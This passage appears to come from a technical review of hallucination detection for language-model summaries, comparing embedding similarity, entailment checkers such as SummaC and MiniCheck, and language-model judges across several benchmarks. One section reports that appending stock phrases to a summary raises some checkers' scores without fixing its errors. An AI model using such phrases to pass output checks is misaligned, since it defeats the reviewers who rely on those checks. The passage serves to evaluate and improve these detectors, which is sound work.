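Cao's repair leaves the embedding model unchanged. A cosine is a sum of contributions, one from each entry in the two embeddings, and some entries help more than others to rank a paraphrase above a negation. If $\bar v_k$ is the average help from entry $k$ over a set of training examples, scaled so that the largest value is 1, its weight is

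$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v_i}}$$

A larger value of $a$ gives more weight to the entries that help. Cao tested the method on a benchmark in which a model must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations and opposite words, so guessing scores 33%. With 200 training examples, average accuracy for the eight recent models rose from 59% to 74%, and 1,000 examples raised it to 75%. Weights learned from simple negations added only about two points on this benchmark. A developer would therefore need training examples of the errors expected in practice. Cao did not test wrong numbers or swapped roles.

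Because the weights are separate from the model, a filter could use the original embeddings to find source sentences and the weighted ones to judge them. *Checking for hallucinations with natural language inference*, a lesson in an online course, separates the two steps more completely. It uses cosine similarity to find the five source sentences closest to each generated sentence, and an entailment model to check whether they support it.

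## A test at a fixed catch rate on language-model answers

In *The Semantic Illusion* (December 2025), independent researcher Debu Sinha tested similarity scores on language-model answers. Sinha set each threshold to catch 95% of hallucinated answers, as a safety-minded developer would, and then counted how many faithful answers it flagged. The false alarm rate was 0% on one dataset and 100% on another. Sinha advised developers to "stop using Cosine Similarity for Safety".

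Most of the texts were answers to questions. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up documents relevant to a question and a language model uses them to answer it, so the documents serve as the source.

### Setting a threshold from known hallucinations

The method, split conformal prediction, starts from a set of answers already known to be hallucinated. Suppose there are ten, and their similarities to their sources, in order, are these invented values:

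> 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.49, 0.53, 0.58, 0.64, 0.71, 0.93

A filter that flags everything up to 0.71 catches nine of the ten hallucinations, but this slightly overstates how well it will do on new data. The ten scores divide the scale into eleven gaps, counting the ones below the lowest score and above the highest. A new hallucination of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of them. Nine gaps lie below 0.71, so the chance of catching it is 9/11, or 82%. With a threshold of 0.93, the chance is 10/11, or 91%. Guaranteeing 95% without flagging everything takes at least 19 examples.

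In general, for $n$ known hallucinations and a target catch rate of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest similarity, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. On the dataset with 100% false alarms, Sinha had 629 known hallucinations, so $k$ was 599. The 30 that looked most faithful were allowed to pass, and the next one down fixed the threshold. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples. With 600 examples, the actual catch rate typically varied by about one percentage point.

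Faithful answers don't affect the choice of threshold. If ten of them score between 0.75 and 0.91, a threshold of 0.71 flags none and one of 0.93 flags all ten. In this example, a single hallucination that closely resembles its source can raise the threshold enough to take the false alarm rate from 0% to 100%.

### The scores and the results

Sinha gave each answer three scores, with higher values meaning more suspect:

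1. The embedding score is one minus the whole answer's best-match similarity. The match is with a document in the original version of the paper and with a sentence in the revision.
2. The entailment score is one minus an entailment model's probability that the answer follows from the source.
3. The word score is the share of the answer's content words that have little overlap with the source.

The main results use the average of the three, on four datasets. For Natural Questions, a collection of questions with known answers, Sinha created hallucinations by pairing each question with a wrong answer from a different document. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) contains hallucinated text collected from ChatGPT. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains the output of six language models, with unsupported passages marked by paid annotators. WikiBio contains biographies written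 by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

| Dataset | Text | False alarm rate at a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between documents | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Answers, summaries and business descriptions by six models | 88% |
| HaluEval | Text by ChatGPT | 100% |

The WikiBio and RAGTruth rates appear only in the original version, which also gives a rate of 90% for RAGTruth's summaries alone and reports the same failure with a stronger OpenAI embedding model. The result on swapped answers is unsurprising, because an answer taken from another document resembles a fully detached translation, the kind of error that embeddings caught most easily.

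### How a fair AUROC can go with useless decisions

The revision adds AUROCs for HaluEval, and they look much better than a false alarm rate of 100%. The third column below shows the false alarm rate each AUROC would imply if the scores followed bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier estimates for BERTScore.

| Score | AUROC | False alarms at 95%, if bell-shaped | False alarms at 95%, reported |
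|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.65 | 86% | 100% |
| Embeddings | 0.72 | 79% | 100% |
| Entailment | 0.81 | 66% | 100% |
| Trained combination of all three | 0.83 | 62% | 100% |

The high false-alarm rate therefore comes mostly from the 95% target. Even with well-behaved scores, an AUROC of 0.72 would mean flagging about 79% of faithful answers at that target, and few users would care about the difference between that and 100%. The conversion from AUROC to false-alarm rate is only approximate, but it worked well for LaBSE on German-English translations, where it predicts 25% false alarms at a 90% catch rate and the actual figure was about 27%.

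AUROC depends on the scores of all the answers, while the false-alarm rate at a high target catch rate depends on the few hallucinations that look most faithful. In the ten-example illustration, nine of the hallucinations score below every faithful answer and one scores above them all. The AUROC is 0.90, but the false-alarm rate at a 90% target is 100%.

The entailment scores on HaluEval show the same pattern. The average probability of entailment was 0.933 for faithful answers and 0.415 for hallucinated ones. But the scores for hallucinated answers clustered at both ends of the scale, and so many were near 1 that catching 95% of these answers required a threshold of about 0.999. Almost every faithful answer also scored below that threshold. At that end of the scale, the filter relies on differences of a thousandth, which are probably weak evidence of whether the source supports an answer.

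A threshold of 0.5 would have worked far better than one set to catch 95% of hallucinations. It could have flagged at most 13% of faithful answers, because otherwise their average score could not have reached 0.933. It would probably have caught about 60% of the hallucinations, since with most scores near 0 or 1, an average of 0.415 means about 40% were near 1. Sinha is right that a high AUROC doesn't make a filter safe. But even though the score fails at a 95% target, a filter that catches 60% of errors with few false alarms could still help someone who reviews flagged sentences, as long as nobody treats the unflagged ones as checked.

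### The judge was not held to the same target

Sinha argues that the task is solvable because GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model used as a judge, had a false alarm rate of only 7% on HaluEval. It read the source and the answer and replied with one word, "faithful" or "hallucination". The test had 200 examples, and the published confidence interval of 3.4% to 13.7% matches 7 false alarms among 100 faithful answers.

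In the original version, the judge caught 67% of the hallucinations at a 7% false alarm rate. The revision lists the same 7% in a column for false alarm rates at a 95% catch rate, next to the 100% for embeddings and entailment. The judge gives one-word answers, so it has no threshold that can be adjusted to catch 95%.

The judge's AUROC raises the same doubt. For a yes-or-no detector, AUROC is the average of the catch rate and the share of faithful answers the detector keeps. Catching 67% of hallucinations and keeping 93% of faithful answers gives 0.80. The revision reports 0.94, which is what the judge would score if it caught 95%. Either Sinha ran the judge again and it did much better with exactly the same false alarm rate, or the 0.94 is based on the target catch rate instead of the measured one. An appendix to the original version gives the judge's false alarm rate as 11%, not 7%.

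In the original version, the embeddings had a false alarm rate of about 78% at a catch rate of 67%. The judge was still far better than the embeddings, but its lead over the entailment model may be modest. By the rough estimate above, the entailment model could catch about 60% of hallucinations with at most 13% false alarms.

The 78% false-alarm rate is odd because flagging answers at random would produce only 67%. At that setting, the embeddings flagged a larger share of faithful answers than of hallucinated ones. An AUROC of 0.72 would normally mean about 35% false alarms at the same catch rate. The embedding scores in the two versions must differ, perhaps because one compares answers with whole documents and the other with sentences.

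The judge's reported cost also changed, from about ten cents per thousand judgments in the original version (two cents for 200) to $15 per thousand in the revision, which calls the extra cost of a judge a "safety tax". At the original price, the judge would cost no more than the three scores together, which the revision puts at ten cents per thousand. The difference in speed is more convincing. The judge takes about 1.8 seconds per answer, and the scores take 12 milliseconds.

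### HaluEval's errors were written on request

The title's "illusion" refers to errors so close in meaning to the source that embeddings can't detect them. Sinha contrasts the artificial errors in Natural Questions with "real" ones in HaluEval, though most of HaluEval is artificial too.

Li, Cheng and colleagues assembled two kinds of material, one of which is a set of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies to users' requests. People who checked the replies found hallucinations in 977 of them, or 19.5%. The requests come without a source document, so a similarity filter has nothing to compare the replies with.

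The other part contains 30,000 hallucinated texts for question answering, dialogue and summarisation, and these do come with sources. The researchers told ChatGPT to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect", and gave it several ways to go wrong, such as contradicting the source or misunderstanding the question. They collected two attempts for each example, then had ChatGPT choose the more plausible one. This is a reasonable way to build a hard test, but it gives little information about the errors a model makes when it tries to answer correctly.

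Sinha's two extremes therefore both result from how the errors were made. Swapped answers are unusually easy to detect, while HaluEval's errors are the ones ChatGPT judged most plausible. Errors from ordinary use could be anywhere between these two in how hard they are to detect.

Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, considered HaluEval for their own benchmark and rejected it. In the question-answering part, the fabricated answers averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14, even though the instructions limited a fabricated answer to about five more words than the correct one. About 90% of the correct answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the fabricated ones.

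These figures imply that flagging every answer of 25 characters or more, without using the source, would catch about 95% of the fabrications with about 10% false alarms. If Sinha's examples came from this part of HaluEval, this rule would have beaten all three scores by a wide margin. It would also have caught far more than the judge's 67%, with a similar number of false alarms.

Short correct answers may also explain why the embeddings did so badly. For example, the correct answer to a HaluEval question about a politician's party is "Conservative". A single word is unlikely to have an embedding close to that of any full sentence in the source. A longer fabricated answer that names the people and places in the question may well be closer. The correct answer would look less supported than the fabrication, which would fit the false alarm rate of 78%. Summary sentences are rarely a single word,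 so this problem would seldom arise in a summary filter.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers also tend to be longer when a model is answering questions rather than fabricating on request, and that length alone often detects them as well as more elaborate methods do. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports a similar gap in a set of questions about company filings, where hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. If a benchmark doesn't match the lengths of hallucinated and faithful answers, it is unclear whether a detector responds to meaning or to length.

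### A much better result that leaves out the source

Another paper seems to contradict Sinha's results on HaluEval. The May 2026 revision of *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.941 for cosine similarity on the question-answering part, compared with 0.72 for Sinha's embeddings.

Sinha measured the answer's similarity to the source, while Marín measured its similarity to the question because he wanted to detect errors when no source is available. His cosine score therefore does not measure whether a source supports the answer. Fabricated answers tended to be similar to the question, probably because they are longer and repeat more of it.

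Marín also tested a measure that does use the source. For an answer $r$, a question $q$ and a source $c$, it divides one angle between embeddings by another:

$$\text{SGI}(r;q,c)=\frac{\theta(r,q)}{\theta(r,c)}$$

A value above 1 means the answer is closer to the source than to the question. Correct answers averaged 1.18 and fabricated ones 0.91. Across five embedding models, the AUROC averaged 0.805, well below the 0.941 for similarity to the question alone. If the scores mainly reflected a lack of support, adding the source should have raised the AUROC.

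Further tests suggest that the signal is specific to HaluEval. Marín estimated the average direction from the embedding of a question to that of its correct answer, then checked whether new answers lay in that direction. The AUROC on HaluEval's question-answering examples was 0.99 when he estimated the direction from examples of the same kind, 0.38 when he used HaluEval's dialogues, and 0.43 when he used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

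Closeness to the question also failed to separate true from false answers on TruthfulQA itself, with an AUROC of 0.478. Both kinds of answer there discuss the same subject. Marín concludes that high scores on benchmarks such as HaluEval partly reflect how a model writes when asked to make things up.

The results therefore don't conflict. A fabricated answer can be close to both the question and the source, in which case Marín's measure would flag it and Sinha's would not. The papers also report different quantities. If scores are bell-shaped, even an AUROC of 0.941 would mean about 29% false alarms at a 95% catch rate. Neither paper supports using a HaluEval result, good or bad, to predict how a summary filter will perform.

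### Natural errors, but whole responses

RAGTruth is a better test for summaries because the models were given a source to summarise. Niu and colleagues had six models summarise 943 news articles. Two annotators marked the unsupported passages in each summary, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. Information missing from the source counted as hallucinated even if it was true. Of the 5,658 summaries, 30% contained at least one marked passage.

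Sinha tested only 65 faithful responses from RAGTruth, and the method flagged 57 of them. That gives a false alarm rate of 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 95%. Even at the low end of that interval, the method flags most faithful responses. The 90% rate for summaries presumably comes from even fewer responses.

Sinha computed one embedding for each whole response, which is a more serious limitation for anyone building a sentence filter. The summaries averaged about 110 words, and those with errors averaged only 1.2 marked passages. An embedding of the whole summary mixes the errors with everything the model got right. In the library example, the sentence about the invented strike has a low similarity on its own, but the two supported sentences would partly hide it in an embedding of the whole summary.

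The RAGTruth result is therefore strong evidence against scoring whole summaries, as Guardrails AI's document-level check does, but weaker evidence about checking sentences one at a time. Splitting a summary into sentences would make added information easier to isolate, though it would help little with changed numbers or reversed statements.

RAGTruth also suggests that using a capable judge isn't enough to solve the problem. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to check the summaries, it caught 97.6% of those with errors, but only 31.5% of its flags were correct. If errors were as common in the test set as in the whole collection, it wrongly flagged about 90% of the error-free summaries. Even if only a fifth of the test summaries had errors, that figure would be above 50%.

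WikiBio is less informative because about 92% of its texts are hallucinated, which leaves few faithful ones for measuring false alarms. Friel and Sanyal also noticed that several of the faithful texts were Wikipedia pages that the model had memorised word for word. Such text would match the Wikipedia article almost exactly, so a similarity filter should easily keep it. The 50% false alarm rate may therefore be lower than it would be for faithful text that the model had not memorised.

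### Do better models make errors harder to detect?

Sinha argues that they do, and proposes that the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers people prefer. People prefer fluent and plausible answers, so a convincing error gets more reward than an obvious one. Over time, the training would remove the errors that embeddings can detect and leave those they can't. The false alarm rates seem to fit this account, rising from 50% for GPT-3 to 88% for the mixture of models in RAGTruth and 100% for ChatGPT.

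The argument is plausible, but these datasets can't establish it, because they differ in task, length and labelling as well as in the model that wrote the text. The ChatGPT errors were also fabricated on request and selected for plausibility, which is enough to make them hard to detect regardless of training.

RAGTruth allows a fairer comparison because all six models worked from the same sources. If better models made subtler errors, GPT-4's errors should be harder to detect than those of Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model from Meta. But the original version of Sinha's paper reports that embeddings fail on both, and calls the failure "model-agnostic". This is only weak evidence against a trend, because a method that already fails on the weaker model can't do much worse on the stronger one.

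GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together produced only 128 (8%) of the 1,686 summaries with marked passages, so the RAGTruth result for summaries mostly describes errors by Llama 2 and Mistral models. A proper test would need many more natural errors from strong models, with a separate label for each sentence, and versions of the same model before and after training on human feedback.

Older summaries offer some support for a weaker version of the claim. Friel and Sanyal examined SummEval, one of the CNN/DailyMail datasets on which BERTScore did fairly well. Some of its summarisation systems produced nearly incoherent text, and a few of the worst systems accounted for many of the errors. Scoring each summary by how improbable it was under a language model tracked human ratings about as well as methods designed to detect hallucinations. Better models rarely write such garbled text, so a detector that relied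 on it would have fewer easy errors to catch.

Similarity still fails on newer models. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, questioned 36 recent models about particular people, tools and other named subjects. They found that embedding similarity to a reference answer gave credit to fluent hallucinations, so they used a language-model judge for their main score. They compared answers with a reference instead of a source, and did not test whether the problem had grown since earlier models.

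Better models also make fewer errors, which lowers a filter's precision. GPT-4 flagged hallucinations in 20% of the SummEval summaries, but in only 3% of the summaries that Friel and Sanyal had ChatGPT write of the same articles. With that change, the precision of a filter with the earlier example's 70% catch rate and 10% false alarm rate would fall from about 64% to 18%, even if the errors were no harder to detect.

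## Entailment models and language-model judges on the same task

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses the same grid of source and summary sentences as a similarity filter, but fills each cell with an entailment model's estimate of the probability that the source sentence entails the summary sentence, instead of a cosine similarity.

### The library grid with entailment scores

Suppose another draft of the library summary reverses the main news and says the council voted to keep the library open. The table adds this sentence as D and gives invented entailment scores for all the sentences so far.

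| Summary sentence | Supported? | Highest cosine | Highest entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 14,000 visits | Yes | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| A, second draft: 41,000 visits | No | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| B: strike | No | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| C: repair bill | Yes | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| D: council keeps library open | No | 0.89 | 0.01 |

An entailment threshold of 0.5 drops all three unsupported sentences. A cosine threshold of 0.65 drops only the sentence about the strike. Entailment also depends on the order of the two texts, so a summary that adds a sale of the site would score low, while one that omits a sale mentioned in the source would score high.

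Sentence C still fails, because no single source sentence entails it. Laban and colleagues recognised this problem and tried grouping the source into blocks of two neighbouring sentences, which raised their best result only from 74.4% to 74.7%. This grouping would not help C, because its evidence is in sentences 3, 4 and 5, which would still span two blocks.

Giving the model the whole source at once keeps the evidence together but can hide errors. In an example from Laban and colleagues, a model that read a whole document and a three-sentence summary gave a 0.91 probability of entailment, although the third sentence was unsupported. In the grid of sentence-pair scores, the best matches for the three sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the low third score exposes the error.

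### Two ways to combine the scores

Laban and colleagues wanted one score per summary. The simpler of their two methods, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot"), takes the best match for each summary sentence and averages the results. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $x_j$ entails summary sentence $t_i$, a summary of $N$ sentences scores

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j E_{ij}$$

Averaging the three best matches above gives 0.67. A sentence filter should skip this step, because one bad sentence in a long summary barely affects the mean. With nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04, the mean is 0.89.

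One wrong score can also determine a sentence's best match, so the second method, SummaC-Conv, uses all the scores for a sentence. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges between 0 and 1, then combines the counts using weights that Laban and colleagues trained on 10,000 artificial examples. With five ranges instead of 50, the scores 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 would become the counts 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1.

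On six news datasets, SummaC-ZS reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1% and SummaC-Conv reached 74.4%. The best earlier method, based on question answering, reached 69.4%. An entailment model that predates BERT, like the one in *FEQA*, scored about 57% in the same comparison.

The tests included no embedding filter, but *TRUE* gives AUROCs for BERTScore on three of the same datasets. The second column shows the balanced accuracies those AUROCs would correspond to if the scores followed bell curves of equal width.

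| Dataset | BERTScore, estimated | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (CNN/DailyMail) | 70% | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| FRANK (both collections) | 76% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| Maynez and colleagues (XSum) | 59% | 58.4% | 66.4% |

The comparison is rough, partly because the two benchmarks converted SummEval's ratings to labels differently. Entailment still clearly leads on SummEval, but the best-match version does no better than BERTScore on XSum, where a summary often draws on several source sentences.

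SummaC-Conv's learned weights did not transfer well to other text. *Metric Ensembles for Hallucination Detection* (Forbes, Katlana and Ortiz, 2023) compared automatic scores with human ratings of the 238 WikiBio biographies. The correlation was 0.67 for SummaC-ZS and 0.50 for SummaC-Conv. Counting shared words gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.67, about as high as SummaC-ZS, and GPT-4 reached 0.89.

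### Small models trained to check support

Ordinary entailment datasets mostly pair single sentences, so they give a model little practice at combining evidence. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a way to create that practice artificially:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences, which gives a supported example.
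4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If the fact no longer follows from what is left, this gives an unsupported example.

A second procedure removes sentences from real documents. The developers combined 14,000 of these examples with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset and trained several small models. The best has 770 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

They tested it on ten datasets in which people had checked claims against documents. Four of the datasets contain summaries, and the middle column below shows the average balanced accuracy over those four. The costs are for all 13,000 test items.

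| Checker | Four summary datasets | All ten datasets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 61.6% | 62.1% | $0.85 |
| SummaC-ZS | 63.3% | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 66.4% | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, best version | 73.8% | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 73.6% | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck matched GPT-4 on summaries at less than 1/400 of the cost. The SummaC scores are lower here than in the original tests, partly because nobody tuned the thresholds for each dataset. Leaving them untuned is closer to how a developer would use these tools on new text.

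Checking sentences one at a time can also hide what a pronoun refers to. Sentence C begins with "Its repair bill", and a checker that sees only this sentence cannot tell whose bill it is. The MiniCheck developers had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences so that each made sense alone, but this lowered their best model's average from 74.7% to 74.1%. Splitting sentences into separate facts lowered it to 73.3%, and would multiply the number of checks by two to four.

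HHEM, from the software company Vectara, is a widely used small checker whose open version has 110 million parameters. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) gives an example of how it treats the direction of entailment. If the source is "I am in the United States" and the response is "I am in California", HHEM gives a score of 0.3, meaning a 30% probability that the two are consistent. A correct entailment model would give a high score if the source and response were swapped.

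Plain entailment models remain in use. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used a small one to score 1,800 clinical-trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A summary sentence counted as faithful if the model gave a probability above 0.5 that the whole trial record entailed it. Using the whole record avoids splitting the evidence, but it can work poorly with some models. When Laban and colleagues compared single summary sentences with whole documents, a model trained on one standard entailment dataset scored 57.4%, against 70.3% with the sentence grid. Adding a fact-checking dataset to the training data removed the disadvantage.

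### Judges on summaries by modern models

A language-model judge can read the whole source and combine evidence from anywhere in it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with trained checkers on four sets of summaries. Most of the researchers worked at Vectara, so they were partly testing their own company's product. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries. It uses the better prompt for each judge, chosen by average result for GPT-4o and by FaithBench result for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

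| Checker | AggreFact (older systems) | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, large | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% | 58.3% |
| HHEM 2.1 | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter successor | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |

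FaithBench is the hardest of the four by design. It contains summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, of 75 articles picked because existing detectors often disagreed on them. Those detectors included HHEM and GPT-4o with the prompt used here, so the scores of both may be unusually low. When Tamber and colleagues split the summaries into separate claims, HHEM's score on FaithBench rose to 66.7%.

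o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0% when its prompt included the other nine summaries of the same article, with human annotations of their errors. It caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones (13%). The method helps rank models on a fixed set of articles, but someone summarising a new article has no annotated summaries to put in the prompt. Even at these rates, if only 5% of summaries contained errors, about three out of four flags would be wrong.

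The quality of the labels limits how well any checker can score. FaithBench's annotators sometimes disagreed, especially about additions that were true but not in the article, and Tamber and colleagues also found some mistaken labels. They left the doubtful categories out of the figures above.

A sentence filter has to classify single sentences, and language-model judges have done worse at this. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model summarised 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. Two trained annotators checked each summary for each type of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. About 70% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination. The judges then had to find the hallucinated ones among 835 sentences.

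GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sentence-level balanced accuracies of 58.6% and 58.4% when the prompt included a simple definition of hallucination. A detailed list of error types raised these to 60.6% and 62.5%. For comparison, a judge that caught 40% of the hallucinated sentences and wrongly flagged 20% of the faithful ones would score 60%.

When the judges looked for one type of error at a time, GPT-5 scored 72.7% and Claude 78.1% on explanations the summariser had added from outside the conversation, but only 58.7% and 53.6% on changed meanings, such as "tofu" for "mushroom". A similarity filter also catches additions more easily than small changes, so a judge may not fully make up for the filter's weakness on small changes. However, Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges simply tolerated more changes in meaning than the annotators, who were strict. Newer models may also do better.

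*Averaging Bias* (2026) reports more encouraging figures for judges. One annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' answers. The open model Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. These rates are not comparable with balanced accuracy, because if 90% of sentences were faithful, a judge that approved everything would disagree on only 10%.

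The remaining errors resemble those that similarity filtering misses. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that changed quantities, reversed cause and effect, and events in the wrong order are still difficult to detect reliably, and that such errors are common in claims that require reasoning or synthesis.

### Scores that respond to the wrong things

A checker can agree with human labels by relying on surface features such as word overlap. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a small classifier to predict the labels from such features. They called an example easy if the classifier was confidently right and hard if it was confidently wrong. Every checker they tested, including SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge, did much worse on the hard examples.

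Some of that drop follows from the design. Hard examples are those where surface features are misleading, so any score loosely related to word overlap should do worse on them. The results of a second experiment are harder to attribute to its design. Ramprasad and Wallace scored the fragment "the document discusses" as if it were a summary. SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and MiniCheck gave it scores more than 0.2 higher on average than they gave the real summaries. Appending stock phrases to real summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summaries' factual errors did.

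In one example, chosen for its large effect, the AlignScore of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after a sentence was added asserting that the summary matched the document. With a threshold of 0.5, the claim would pass even though it hadn't changed. This can matter even when nobody is trying to game the filter, because language models often begin summary sentences with phrases like "The article discusses".

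The GPT-4o-mini judge's scores hardly changed in response to these phrases but rose with real corrections. Its weakness was that it sometimes relied on background knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it altered Wikipedia articles, each with one summary that matched the altered text and another that was factually true but unsupported by it. The judge preferred the unsupported summary in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. Background knowledge may also have helped GPT-4 on WikiBio, where it could recognise false biographical details without relying on the source.

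Entailment models have a different problem with long sources, since every extra passage is another chance for a false match. In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) checked statements about telephone conversations, first against a passage selected by people and then against the whole conversation, split into five-line pieces. The table shows the share of statements the model classified correctly at three thresholds.

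| Threshold | Unsupported, selected passage | Unsupported, whole conversation | Supported, selected passage | Supported, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 63.6% | 39.7% | 88.4% | 92.2% |
| 0.95 | 71.6% | 49.9% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| 0.98 | 77.1% | 61.4% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

At 0.90, searching the whole conversation cut the catch rate from 63.6% to 39.7%. Many misses involved the wrong tense or speaker. In one, speaker A said that "he" acts in the television series *Murphy Brown*, and the model accepted the statement that A acts in it. Some of the dataset's labels are doubtful, and all its annotators agreed on only half of the statements originally collected.

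Sung and colleagues still prefer entailment to judges, because it shows which passage supports each fact, while a judge's score can be hard to trace. They also cite evidence that judges favour their own output. Tamber and colleagues found little sign of this in a small comparison, where Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second for fewest hallucinations, behind o3-mini, while two other judges ranked it first.

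Trained checkers can also be unreliable on unfamiliar subjects. Sardana compared HHEM, two larger trained checkers, a GPT-4o-mini judge and a Cleanlab product on six question-answering datasets. Some trained checkers did little better than chance on some datasets, and only the judge and Cleanlab's product seemed useful on questions that required counting or arithmetic. Cleanlab hosts the comparison's code, and its product did best or nearly best on every dataset. The labels recorded whether answers were correct, not whether the source supported them.

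### A direct comparison from AWS

None of the benchmarks above includes a plain embedding filter. Employees of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, did include one in a comparison of four detectors on AWS's *Artificial Intelligence* blog. In *Detect hallucinations for RAG-based systems*, Afolabi, Taleb and colleagues used three sets of questions, source texts and answers, one from Wikipedia and two artificial. They tested these methods:

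- Token overlap measures how many words the answer shares with the source.
- Semantic similarity is one minus the cosine between embeddings of the answer and the source.
- The prompted judge is a language model that gives each statement a hallucination score from 0 to 1.
- The sampling-based checker generates several more answers to the same question and flags sentences that differ from them, on the theory that invented details vary more than facts do.

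| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.02 | One per sentence |
| Prompted judge | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Sampling-based checker | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.90 | One more than the number of samples |

Semantic similarity caught only 2% of the hallucinations. The four rows together imply that about half of the answers were hallucinated, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been about as accurate. The sampling-based checker caught the most hallucinations, but it wrongly flagged roughly 35% to 40% of the sound answers, compared with 3% or 4% for the judge.

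The poor result for similarity reflects one badly placed threshold more than a weakness of similarity in general. With a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.02, the detector flagged only about one answer in a hundred. Afolabi and colleagues advise tuning the threshold for each dataset but report neither the thresholds they used nor an AUROC, which would show how well the scores ranked the answers. Their sample code also embeds the whole source and the whole answer as one vector each, which would blur local errors as whole-summary scores do on RAGTruth.

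The cost column is misleading too. It counts an embedding call and a judge call equally, although an embedding call is usually much cheaper.

AWS has a commercial interest in such comparisons. It sells the judge used in the sample code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through its Bedrock service, though the embedding model was also an Amazon product. AWS also sells a ready-made check, which Amazon claims can remove up to 75% of hallucinations in summaries and document-based answers (Tech Brew, *Amazon's new safeguards aim to cut down on AI fictions*, 2024). *In-Context Learning for Scalable and Online Hallucination Detection in RAGs* (Albanese, 2024), by another AWS employee, also reports that a judge working sentence by sentence had a higher F1 than similarity baselines.

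### Similarity as a first stage

A similarity filter can still be useful in front of a stronger checker because it is fast. Delay matters in customer service, and *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, by Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues, criticises existing detectors for ignoring it. The filter also gives a number directly, whereas a program has to interpret a judge's reply and can get it wrong. If the AWS sample code can't read the reply as a number, it is meant to record a score of 0, which counts the statement as fully supported.

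One two-stage design clears high-scoring sentences and sends only the rest to a judge. If the filter costs $c_1$ per sentence, the judge costs $c_2$, and the filter forwards a share $f$ of the sentences, the cost per sentence is

$$c_1+f\,c_2$$

The filter saves money only if $c_1 < (1-f)\,c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs per sentence of running the filter and the judge, and $f$ is the fraction of all sentences that the filter forwards to the judge. The combined catch rate is the share of unsupported sentences that the filter forwards, multiplied by the judge's catch rate on those sentences.

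In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, the filter flagged 130, including 35 of the 50 unsupported ones. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the unsupported sentences it reads and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. The table uses the costs and speeds Sinha gave for whole answers, including the two very different prices for the judge.

| | Judge on every sentence | Similarity first |
|---|---|---|
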